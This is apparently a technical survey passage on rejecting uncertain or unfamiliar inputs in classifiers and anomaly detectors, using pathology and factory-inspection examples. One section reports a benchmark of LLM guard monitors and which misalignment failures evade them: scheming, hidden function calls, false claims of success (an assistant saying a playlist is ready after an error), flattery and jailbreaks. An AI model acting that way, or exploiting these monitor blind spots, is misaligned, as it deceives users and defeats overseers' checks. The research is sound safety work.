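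The rule is optimal only if the laboratory knows the true class probabilities, both densities and the weights. It also handles slides from the new scanner poorly. If P_out includes them, the rule applies the penalty c_out for accepting them even when the classifier is right, and the laboratory again raises alarms on harmless change. Xia and Bouganis avoid this by counting an input as outside only if it comes from a class that the classifier never learned. But then a new-scanner slide belongs to neither distribution, so the optimality guarantee does not cover it.

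### A case where the price of a missed tumour decides

Suppose the laboratory sets c_in = 0.1 and considers two values of c_out. The table gives the left side of the rule for three slides. The laboratory should reject a slide if its value is above 0.1.

| Slide | Chance of error, if familiar | Density ratio | Value at c_out = 0.02 | Value at c_out = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adenocarcinoma | 1% | 0.1 | 0.011, accept | 0.014, accept |
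| Ambiguous familiar slide | 50% | 0.1 | 0.442, reject | 0.430, reject |
| Confident answer, unusual tissue | 4% | 2 | 0.075, accept | 0.134, reject |

For the slide with unusual tissue, the sum is 0.88 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.075 when c_out is 0.02, and 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.134 when c_out is 0.05. The decision changes from accepting the slide to sending it for a reread at a c_out of about 0.033. Chow's rule alone would accept this slide, because a 4% chance of error is too low to justify a reread.

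Suppose the laboratory receives one slide of a new tumour type for every 44 familiar ones. Setting c_out = 0.02 then means counting a missed new tumour as exactly as bad as an ordinary misreading, and setting c_out = 0.05 means counting it as about 2.6 times as bad. The slide is twice as likely under the outside distribution, but because new tumours are so rare, the chance that it shows one is only about 4%. Whether that chance justifies a pathologist's time depends on how bad it would be to miss a new tumour, which no detector can compute from the image.

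### SIRC, an earlier recipe

Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a practical way to combine two scores, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It takes a confidence score S₁, such as MSP, and a novelty score S₂ that is low for unfamiliar inputs, and computes

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

The system accepts inputs with a high C. For MSP, S₁max is 1, so S₁max − S₁ measures the classifier's uncertainty. The exponential increases that uncertainty when the input looks unfamiliar. For S₂, Xia and Bouganis used either the sum of absolute feature values or the negative of the residual length that ViM uses. They set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation, so the method needs no unfamiliar images.

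With these settings, an image with an average S₂ has its doubt multiplied by 1.05, which hardly changes MSP's ranking. The factor is 2 when S₂ is three standard deviations below average and 8.4 when it is five below. A slide with 4% doubt and features this unusual therefore gets the same score as a normal-looking slide with about 32% doubt.

With a ResNet-50 on the 200 ImageNet classes, adding the residual to MSP lowered the AUROC for separating correct from misclassified familiar images by less than 0.2 points. Xia and Bouganis also set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images and measured the share of outside images it accepted. Adding the residual reduced this share from 43% to 35% on average over nine collections. The share fell from 57% to 11% for random noise but stayed at 60% for classes similar to the known ones.

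SIRC is also fairly safe when the novelty score is bad. On colonoscopy video frames, the residual alone did worse than guessing, yet SIRC let through only 27.3%, against 26.5% for MSP. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy, let through 45%, compared with 14% for energy alone. But plain MSP was still the best choice when familiar errors made up nearly all of the risk.

Multiplication can fail to reject a novel input when the classifier is extremely confident. If its doubt about a small-cell slide is 0.01%, a factor of 8.4 raises it only to 0.08%, which is still below any sensible rejection threshold. In the weighted sum, a large density ratio alone can lead to rejection. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form, so SIRC cannot be optimal in general.

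### The density ratio is the hard part

*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) derives almost the same rule by requiring the system to accept a minimum share of familiar inputs, rather than limiting the total number of rejections. The best score is again the chance of error plus a multiple of the density ratio, so the boundary between accepting and rejecting is a straight line when these two quantities are plotted against each other. An advantage of this version is that engineers don't need to know how common outside inputs are.

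They also prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone unless it makes assumptions about the distributions. The same familiar slides are compatible with many outside distributions, and the best decisions can differ between them. Li and colleagues raised the same problem for novelty detection.

An engineer can either substitute an existing novelty score for the density ratio and hope that it is close enough, or collect unlabelled inputs during deployment and learn the ratio from them. POSCOD, a method from Franc and colleagues, learns the ratio. It trains a small classifier to tell known familiar images from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and outside ones, then converts the classifier's output into a density ratio, correcting for the familiar images in the mixture.

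The table shows their results with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The measure averages a combined risk over all required acceptance rates, and lower is better. The risk gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of outside images accepted. SSB-hard contains new classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's.

| Score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
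| MSP | 17.5% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| SIRC, MSP with GradNorm | 17.0% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Weighted sum, MSP with ReAct | 17.9% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.3% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| SIRC, MSP with learned ratio | 14.3% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Weighted sum, MSP with learned ratio | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

With a learned ratio, the weighted sum does far better than any other method. The ratio alone does worse than MSP on two of the three collections, which is good evidence that both terms matter. But with off-the-shelf novelty scores, the theory is little help in choosing a formula. SIRC does better on SSB-hard and the weighted sum does better on the other two collections, and neither improves much on MSP when the new classes are close to the known ones.

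The best results also depend on having many outside images. In this experiment, half of the unlabelled images were outside images from the same collection as the test images. A laboratory might see only a few small-cell slides a month, and the next new tumour could be of another type.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested how a learned rule performs when the outside images used for training differ in kind from those in the test data. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that also counts accepted outside images as mistakes, so lower is better. CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and textures were the novelty. The learned rule scored 0.218 when its unlabelled sample contained textures, compared with 0.318 for a rule that used only familiar data. When the sample contained random photographs instead, the learned rule lost its advantage, scoring 0.249 compared with 0.241 for the familiar-data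 rule.

A poor substitute for the ratio can make the weighted sum worse than MSP alone. On ImageNet, Narasimhan and colleagues' weighted sum of MSP and the residual beat both MSP and SIRC on five of eight outside collections. When they replaced the residual with the sum of absolute feature values, the weighted sum did worse than MSP on all eight. A laboratory that cannot check its novelty score on real examples of new tumours would be safer with SIRC, even though the weighted sum is better in theory.

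### Two scores with two thresholds

A simpler design keeps the two scores apart. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, the system accepts an answer only if

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID.

The score s_OOD is high for inputs that look familiar, and s_ID is high for answers that are probably right. Each score has its own threshold, so engineers don't have to convert a distance into a density ratio or put the two scores on the same scale. But because the thresholds are applied separately, a slide that barely passes both is accepted even if the two risks together would justify a reread.

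The paper measures such a pair of scores in two ways. DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. For any pair of thresholds,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

and DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair achieves.

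The laboratory has 700 familiar slides, of which the classifier classifies 630 correctly, and 100 slides of new tumour types. If a threshold on MSP accepts 600 correct answers, 35 errors on familiar slides and 45 new tumours, precision is 600/680, recall is 600/700, and F1 is 87.0%. If adding a novelty threshold removes 25 of the new tumours and 5 correct answers, F1 rises to 88.1%. A perfect pair of scores would reach only 94.7%, because the denominator of recall includes the 70 misclassified familiar slides.

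DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower values are better. It defines coverage as the share of familiar inputs accepted and counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse, because setting the second score's threshold low enough switches it off. Double scoring therefore does at least as well as single scoring by definition, and we can learn only the size of the gain from the experiments.

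The experiments use OpenOOD's test images, with MSP as the error score and more than a dozen alternatives as the novelty score. Novel images are either "near", meaning new classes that resemble the known ones (such as CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 classifier), or "far", such as handwritten digits or textures. The table shows selected results, with DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Classifier and novelty score | DS-F1, near | DS-F1, far | DS-AURC, near | DS-AURC, far |
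|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSP only | 67.4% | 57.0% | 202 | 368 |
| CIFAR-100, ViM | 67.5% | 58.9% | 198 | 321 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour distance | 67.7% | 58.3% | 197 | 335 |
| ImageNet, MSP only | 70.6% | 79.1% | 241 | 98 |
| ImageNet, ViM | 70.6% | 79.2% | 232 | 82 |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance | 70.6% | 79.3% | 226 | 77 |

On CIFAR-100, ViM cut DS-AURC by 13% for far novelty but only 2% for near novelty. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance cut it by 21% for far novelty and 6% for near novelty. This pattern fits SIRC's results on noise and on similar classes. A rare lung cancer such as small-cell is near novelty for the laboratory's classifier, so a second score of this kind will probably help less with small-cell slides than with slides of the wrong organ.

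A second score can still help with near novelty. When DINOv3, a much stronger pretrained network, was fine-tuned on ImageNet, adding ReAct raised DS-F1 from 75.4% to 76.8% on near novelty and from 84.4% to 85.3% on far novelty. The gain was slightly larger for near novelty. Better training can also help more than a second score. On CIFAR-100, a training recipe called SURE+, which combines extra image distortions, weight averaging and other changes, raised near-novelty DS-F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% with MSP alone.

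### Thresholds picked on the evaluation data

Both measures use the thresholds that give the best result on the labelled evaluation images. A laboratory has to choose its thresholds before the slides arrive, so a published DS-F1 is an upper limit on what those scores would have achieved on that test with thresholds chosen in advance.

One experiment in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* shows how far below the limit a real system can fall. The system used MSP and ReAct on a CIFAR-100 classifier. The experiment chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, then tested the system with handwritten digits as the novel inputs. The table gives F1 on the test images.

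| Images used to choose thresholds | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images and CIFAR-10 | 24.4% | 24.9% | 26.0% |
| The test images themselves | 27.2% | 30.3% | 31.9% |

With realistic thresholds, adding the second score improved on MSP alone by 1.6 points. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of novelty lowered the result by 5.9 points. ReAct alone with an ideal threshold (30.3%) would have beaten the pair of scores with realistic thresholds (26.0%). The thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 required an MSP of at least 0.93, while the best ones for digits required only 0.37, so the realistic MSP threshold was much too high.

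The paper presents these results as a sign that double scoring generalises, because the pair still beat either score alone. However, the loss from badly placed thresholds was larger than that gain. The laboratory should choose its pair on one rare tumour type, test it on another, and report the F1 at the chosen thresholds rather than the best F1 possible.

### The same design for conversations with language models

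Companies that deploy large language models often also run a guard model, which reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Like a slide classifier, a guard model can be confidently wrong about something its training data did not cover. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a novelty score can catch some of these failures.

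Failures that are new to commercial guard models are hard to find, because those models were trained on huge safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests the monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from that set. The underlying language models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of such behaviour, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training data.

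To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had another language model look for each test set's defining feature in the training data. It found matches in under 1% of conversations in most cases, but in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations for "controlling" behaviour. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the model doing the checking.

In one example, every function call in a guard model's training data succeeds and is labeled "safe", so the model learns to associate function calls with safety. In the test, a call to create a playlist returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. The guard model does not flag the failure.

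Feng and colleagues added two novelty scores:

- The Mahalanobis score uses the guard model's internal activations at the last token (roughly, the last word) of a conversation. They fitted one normal distribution to the activations from safe training conversations and measured how far a new conversation lies from it.
- The perplexity score measures how surprising the words are. They trained a language model to predict safe conversations, then averaged its surprise over every token of a new one.

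They combined the scores as

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x),

a weighted sum like the one in the cost-based rule. But they did not set λ from the cost of a missed failure. They used the largest value that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They then set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught, with monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

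| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about function calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
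| Scheming (hidden harmful plans) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the improvement from adding both novelty scores to the guard model. The abstract gives a rise from 39% to 45%, while the main text gives a gain of 7 percentage points. The 7 points come from the averages in the table, 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both novelty scores. An appendix gives 44.8% for the same combination, which rounds to the abstract's 45%.

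These averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model catches easily. Over the seven new kinds of failure alone, the share caught rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger than the paper's headline gain, but it starts from a lower point, and most new failures still go undetected.

Nearly all of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. Perplexity worked well on flattery because many of the words are unusual. In a false claim about a function call, only a few words are out of place, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them. The Mahalanobis score helped most with failures whose activations lay away from the line between familiar safe and unsafe conversations, but it still caught fewer than 10% of them.

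The gain also depends on the false alarm rate and the model. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the average by only 1.8 points. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the average rose by 0.4 points at the 1% rate, though Feng and colleagues suspect they trained that model poorly. Results were more encouraging with the Qwen2.5 family, where a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both novelty scores caught 36.7% on average, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter one alone (36.0%).

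More varied safety training may be a simpler solution, but it helped much more with some failures than others. When Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failures to the training data and tested on the seventh, the 9-billion-parameter guard model caught 82% of the scheming, up from 37%, but still only 2% of the insecure code.

### Harmless conversations that look new

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to conversations like those in training. To test a harmless shift, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran the same monitors on them at the same thresholds.

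| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with a language model's own rating of its uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

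The Mahalanobis score flagged almost every safe conversation in Swahili, which would make the monitor useless for a service with many Swahili speakers. Adding perplexity alone raised far fewer alarms, and its average was only 2.6 points lower than with both scores. Asking a separate language model to rate its certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable raised hardly any alarms, but it helped less and lowered the average with the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

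Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations it caught. This repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are safe, but the next unfamiliar language may need its own examples. The benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't test whether the repaired monitor would still catch them. The guard model's false alarm rate of 0.0% has the same limitation, since a guard model that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same result.

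## Building detectors that ignore harmless change

Repairs like the one for Swahili come only after someone has noticed the false alarms. Designers can try to prevent such alarms by making a detector insensitive to nuisance factors, which are properties of the input, such as lighting or scanner type, that should not affect whether the input is flagged as anomalous. The detector must still be able to find real anomalies.

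### Subtracting style from the score

SEM, the score that Yang and colleagues proposed with their full-spectrum test, tries to cancel style in three steps.

1. Take an image's features x from the last layer of the network. They reflect both content and style. Fit a probability model p(x) to the features of the training images.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. These statistics, xₙ, mostly reflect style, such as contrast and colour. Fit a second model p(xₙ).
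3. Compute SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ). Low values raise the alarm.

If content and style vary independently, p(x) is the probability of the content times the probability of the style, so the subtraction leaves only the content. Here are made-up values for three of the laboratory's slides.

| Slide | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma, old scanner | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Adenocarcinoma, new scanner | −17 | −11 | −6 |
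| Small-cell carcinoma, old scanner | −17 | −4 | −13 |

The features alone give the new-scanner slide and the small-cell slide the same score. SEM flags only the small-cell slide.

In the chest X-ray benchmark, SEM detected the bone X-rays and CT scans with an average AUROC of 97%. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 80%, and MSP averaged 22%, far worse than guessing.

SEM did badly when style was the main clue. Its AUROC for telling small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from chest X-rays was 52.5%, against 77% for the Mahalanobis distance. A photograph's style is very improbable for an X-ray, so subtracting log p(xₙ) cancels most of the drop in log p(x). In a test on handwritten digits that included no shifted digits, SEM let through 53% of very different images at a threshold that passed 95% of the digits. Energy let through 0.4%, and the style model alone let through none.

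The subtraction also contributed less than one would expect from the formula. In the full-spectrum test on digits, p(x) alone detected letters and clothing with an AUROC of 87.3%, and SEM reached 88.5%. On photographs and textures, the subtraction helped more, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the style model alone did better still, at 72.6%.

### Outliers that change the object and keep the background

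*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, a method that changes the training data instead of the score. SONA is a form of outlier exposure that makes its own unfamiliar images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step.

1. Add noise to a training image, such as a photograph of a barn, for a random number of steps.
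2. Start removing the noise. At each step, compare the generator's predictions with and without the label "barn". The label makes a large difference where the barn is and very little difference in the background.
3. Steer the generator away from "barn" in the first region and preserve the second. Steer it towards a new label, such as "airliner", only in the places where that label makes the largest difference, leaving out the preserved background.
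4. Train the classifier to label the original images correctly and to give the edited ones equal probabilities for every class. An extra loss term reduces the information that an edited image's features share with those of its original.

With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, SONA detected similar new classes with an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 83.3% for MSP and 84.8% for outlier exposure with real photographs. The classifier's accuracy did not fall. But in the full-spectrum version of this test, SONA's AUROC fell to 58.2%, against 54.4% for MSP.

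A likely reason is that SONA addresses only half the problem. An edited image has much the same style as its original, so the classifier has to rely on the object to tell them apart. But the training data still contain no familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as a cartoon barn, so the classifier isn't trained to accept them.

### When a factory has only pictures of good parts

Many factories have no classifier and hardly any images of defects. Their detectors usually build a reference from images of good parts and measure how far each new image is from it. A change in lighting can therefore make a good part look defective.

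Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much damage this does. They used MVTec LOCO, a collection of photographs of five products that contains structural and logical anomalies, and tested only the logical ones, such as missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank its contents by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes adds or removes a part.

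| Detector | AUROC, original images | AUROC, mixed conditions | Points lost within conditions | Points lost across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The last two columns separate two kinds of failure. A loss within conditions means the detector is worse at ranking defective products above good ones even when all the images are equally dark. A loss across conditions means scores change with the lighting, so a dark picture of a good product can score higher than a bright picture of a defective one. SALAD's loss is mostly across conditions, and a factory that knows its lighting could repair much of it by setting a threshold for each condition. Changing thresholds cannot restore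 CSAD's ranking within a condition.

### Correcting the reference instead of the features

Perhaps the detector's features still distinguish good parts from bad ones and only the reference is out of date. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, tested this by leaving the features alone and rebuilding the reference from 16 normal images taken under the new conditions. They measured the share of the lost AUROC that came back,

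φ = (A_rebuilt − A_shifted) / (A_source − A_shifted).

If a detector fell from 90% to 60% and a new reference raised it to 87%, φ would be 0.9, because the new reference recovered 27 of the 30 lost points. The experiments covered detectors built on four pretrained networks, in every condition where a detector lost at least five points. The median φ was between 0.93 and 0.99 for each network, and φ was at least 0.5 in 39 of the 40 cases.

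A factory rarely has 16 checked images from every new set-up, so their method, Renormaly, first tries to anticipate the change.

1. **Train a pair of networks.** A fixed "teacher" network computes features for each patch of an image. A "student" learns to predict them from a partly hidden version of the image, using only good parts. The difference between the two, the residual, stays near a known average for good parts and moves away from it at a defect.
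2. **Find the nuisance directions.** Make altered copies of the training images, with different brightness, contrast, colour temperature, shading or background. Subtract each original's features from those of its copies, and keep the directions in which the features changed most.
3. **Cap the change in a new image.** For each direction, take the median size of the deviation over all patches. If it is larger than in a typical training image, shrink the deviation in every patch by the same factor.
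4. **Use any new normal images.** If the factory has a few checked images from the new set-up, shift the residuals so that the average of these images matches the old reference. Because a few images give a noisy average, multiply the shift by w = 1 − (estimated noise / squared size of the shift), or by zero if that is negative.

The third step relies on lighting changes affecting nearly the whole picture and most defects affecting a small part of it. Suppose new lamps make a typical patch deviate by 4 units instead of 1, and a burnt spot deviates by 12. Renormaly divides every deviation by 4, so a typical patch returns to 1 and the spot, at 3, still stands out.

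Cao and colleagues tested Renormaly on two image datasets with real changes. AeBAD-S shows aero-engine blades with different backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, and RobustAD shows metal parts, circuit boards and piles of bags. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | AeBAD-S, no new images | RobustAD, no new images | AeBAD-S, four new images | RobustAD, four new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
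| Best of six competitors | 79.5% | 74.6% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Renormaly without its correction | 84.1% | 83.0% | – | – |
| Renormaly | 87.6% | 85.4% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Without new images, Renormaly leads by 8.1 and 10.8 points. Its correction accounts for only 3.5 and 2.4 of those points, and the rest comes from a better starting detector. About a third of the correction's gain doesn't depend on finding the right directions, since capping random directions added 1.2 and 0.9 points.

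The correction helps much more with a weaker network. With DINOv2, which the competing method Dinomaly also uses, the detector scored 78.3% on AeBAD-S without the correction, just below Dinomaly's 79.5%. The correction raised the detector's score to 90.6%.

These AUROCs compare images only within one set of conditions, so they don't measure the kind of large loss SALAD had across conditions. A factory would have to check whether one threshold still works after the lamps change.

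### Earlier methods that taught the features to ignore style

Renormaly's altered copies resemble those in GNL, an older method from a different group. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) used such copies to retrain RD4AD, another teacher-student detector, and reduced the effect of style twice.

During training, GNL makes two distorted copies of each normal image and penalises any difference between their features and the original's. It applies this penalty in the middle of the network, where features describe objects, and near the end of the student, where they describe edges and corners.

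At test time, GNL picks a random normal training image and sorts the feature values of that image and the test image in the teacher's early layers. It then moves the test image's largest value towards the training image's largest, the second largest towards the second largest, and so on. The test image's values come to resemble those of the training images, while their arrangement, which carries most of the content, stays the same.

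| Test images | AUROC, RD4AD | AUROC, GNL |
|---|---|---|
| Factory products, original | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Factory products, altered contrast | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| Factory products, added noise | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Factory products, blurred | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten digits, original | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Handwritten digits, coloured backgrounds | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| Photographs of objects and animals | 81.5% | 87.7% |
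| Cartoons of the same classes | 60.3% | 68.0% |

GNL usually gained several points under shift and lost up to about two on original images, although on photographs it gained six. Even where it gained most, it scored around 70%, which is too low for most uses. On the real changes in AeBAD-S, GNL scored 74.7% in the Renormaly tests, behind Dinomaly. Dinomaly has no special protection against shift but uses a stronger pretrained network.

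Inventing distortions is unnecessary if the normal images already come from several places. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses differences between hospitals instead. In its causal argument, an image consists of content, which determines whether it is an anomaly, and style, which depends on the environment E, here the hospital. A representation Z that depends only on content should therefore have the same distribution in every hospital.

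There is a complication if some hospitals see more tumours than others, because their images then differ in content too. In that case, the distributions have to match only among images with the same status W, where W = 0 means normal and W = 1 means anomalous. The training set contains only normal images, so Carvalho and colleagues add this penalty to the detector's usual training loss:

Ω = Σ MMD( p(Z | W = 0, E = e), p(Z | W = 0, E = e′) ),

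with a sum over all pairs of different hospitals e and e′. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions from samples of each.

A small penalty is necessary for an invariant representation but doesn't guarantee a useful one. A representation that gives every image the same value has no penalty. Less extreme representations can also fail. Suppose an object has three measurements and is normal when the first two are equal, while the third depends on the hospital. A representation that keeps only the first measurement is unaffected by the hospital, but it cannot distinguish the normal pair (1, 1) from the abnormal pair (1, 2).

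Carvalho and colleagues tried the penalty on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. They trained six detectors on normal tissue from three hospitals and tested how well they found tumours at the other two. The penalty raised every detector's average AUROC at the new hospitals, but by very different amounts. Red PANDA went from 69.6% to 76.1%, STFPM from 75.3% to 77.1%, and CFA from 60.1% to 60.3%. No detector averaged much above 77%, so the penalty doesn't remove the need for a classifier trained on tumours. The penalty also requires a record of where each image came from, which hospitals usually have.

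### Training on edited defects

Efe and Temizel dropped the comparison with a normal reference. Their approach resembles SONA's in that an edited picture and its original differ in content but have nearly the same lighting and camera position.

1. A person describes a correct product. For a box of pushpins, each of the 15 compartments holds exactly one pin.
2. A language model, GPT-5, proposes 20 ways to break the description and writes an editing instruction for each, such as adding a second pin to one compartment.
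3. An image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, applies one instruction to each normal image. A person, helped by another model, removes edits that failed.
4. A clustering step splits normal images into groups where necessary. Juice bottles form four groups, which follow the type of fruit. With a single group, the classifier might learn that cherry juice and an orange label are each normal and miss the wrong combination.
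5. A classifier learns to recognise the normal groups and the types of defect. The anomaly score is 1 minus the total probability of the normal groups.

This classifier's score fell only from 93.2% to 92.5% under the mixed conditions, even though its training included no darkening or shrinking. A version trained with both scored 94.9% on the original images and 94.1% on the mixed ones. CSAD scored higher on the original images, at 97.7%, so a factory with tightly controlled lighting may prefer it.

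The experiment doesn't show why the classifier is so stable. Its score compares evidence for "normal" with evidence for "defective", and darkness may reduce both about equally. Training on blur, noise and other distortions may also have helped. Efe and Temizel did not separately test real defects of types missing from the list. They also tested only artificial changes in brightness and size, whereas real low light adds camera noise and uneven shadows.

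### The choice of what to ignore can be wrong

Each of these methods depends on someone deciding which changes are harmless. In Renormaly that decision is the list of alterations, in GNL it is the list of distortions, and in Carvalho and colleagues' method it is the assumption that differences between normal images from different hospitals don't matter. An algorithm cannot make this decision from normal images alone. A browner picture may result from warmer lamps in one factory and a burnt part in another, and pictures of good parts don't show what a burnt one looks like.

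Researchers disagree even about simple factors such as position. Cao and colleagues removed sideways shifts from GNL's distortions because a shifted part might be defective. Carvalho and colleagues treated position as a nuisance in their experiments with digits. Both choices are reasonable, since moving a digit within the picture doesn't change which digit it is, while a screw in the wrong place is a fault.

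Whether a change is harmless also depends on its direction and size. Efe and Temizel darkened their images but did not brighten them, because overexposure can turn a bright area white and erase a part. They zoomed out but not in, because zooming in can cut off parts at the edge. In a list of nuisances, "up to 60% darker" is therefore a much better entry than "brightness", which is too vague.

Suppose a camera measures how brown each part is. Good parts average 0 and burnt parts average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the reading separates them with an AUROC of 98%.

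| Change | Best possible AUROC from the reading |
|---|---|
| New lamps add 2 to every reading | 98% |
| The light varies from part to part, with a standard deviation of 2 | 83% |
| The detector ignores brownness | 50% |

With the new lamps, the factory only has to move its reference by 2. With the varying light, some information is permanently lost, because a brown reading could come from either cause. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result in *Renormaly*. For normally distributed features, a shift that is the same for every image does no harm, while one that varies from image to image does harm exactly when it affects the combination of features that separates defects from good parts.

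Ignoring brownness is the worst choice in either case, which is a good argument for limiting a nuisance factor instead of deleting it. In Renormaly's experiments, removing the nuisance directions completely also did worse than capping them, with an AUROC 1.1 points lower on AeBAD-S and 1.8 points lower on RobustAD. These are averages over all defects, and the loss could be much larger for a defect that consists mainly of a colour change.

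Capping can also hide defects that cover most of the image. Renormaly estimates the effect of lighting from the median patch, which a defect can raise only so far if it covers less than half of the image. If a part is burnt all over, the median rises with the burn, and the correction shrinks the burn as if it were lighting. The detector may still detect a change in texture, but the most obvious sign of the burn is gone.

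Carvalho and colleagues' penalty has the same problem. They conjecture that matching normal images is enough when anomalies don't affect style. A burnt part violates that condition because the defect changes the colour.

The new scanner and the new stain both change the colours of the laboratory's slides, but only the stain raises the error rate. A detector that ignored all colour changes would raise no alarm for either. The laboratory should instead rescan old slides on the new scanner, measure how the features change, and make the detector tolerate only that change. If the stain alters the features in the same way, the laboratory cannot use them to tell the two apart, and needs its equipment records or some slides with known diagnoses.

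### Checking for a lost defect before deployment

A factory can find out what a more tolerant detector misses by comparing it with the ordinary version on the same parts.

1. For each factor on the list, write down the range to ignore and ask an inspector which defects could look like it. For colour temperature, the answer might be burns, rust and the wrong coating.
2. Collect examples of those defects, or make some by burning a few parts. Include defects that cover the whole part as well as small ones.
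3. Photograph good and defective parts under both the usual and the changed conditions. A test with only good parts under the new lamps would reward a detector that never raises an alarm.
4. Set both detectors to flag 5% of good parts under the usual conditions, then compare their alarm rates for each type of defect separately.
5. Mix the conditions and repeat the comparison, to see whether the same threshold works for all of them.

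Here are made-up results for the usual and the warmer lamps, with 100 defective parts.

| Parts | Number | Flagged by ordinary detector | Flagged by tolerant detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, usual lamps | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Good, warmer lamps | 1,000 | 70% | 8% |
| Scratched, usual lamps | 80 | 90% | 90% |
| Small burn, usual lamps | 15 | 93% | 87% |
| Burnt all over, usual lamps | 5 | 100% | 20% |

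The tolerant detector removes most of the false alarms under the warmer lamps and still catches 86% of all defects, compared with 91% for the ordinary detector. But it misses four of the five parts that are burnt all over, while the ordinary detector catches all five. Five parts are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, so the factory should burn more parts and test the detector on them before deciding whether to use it.

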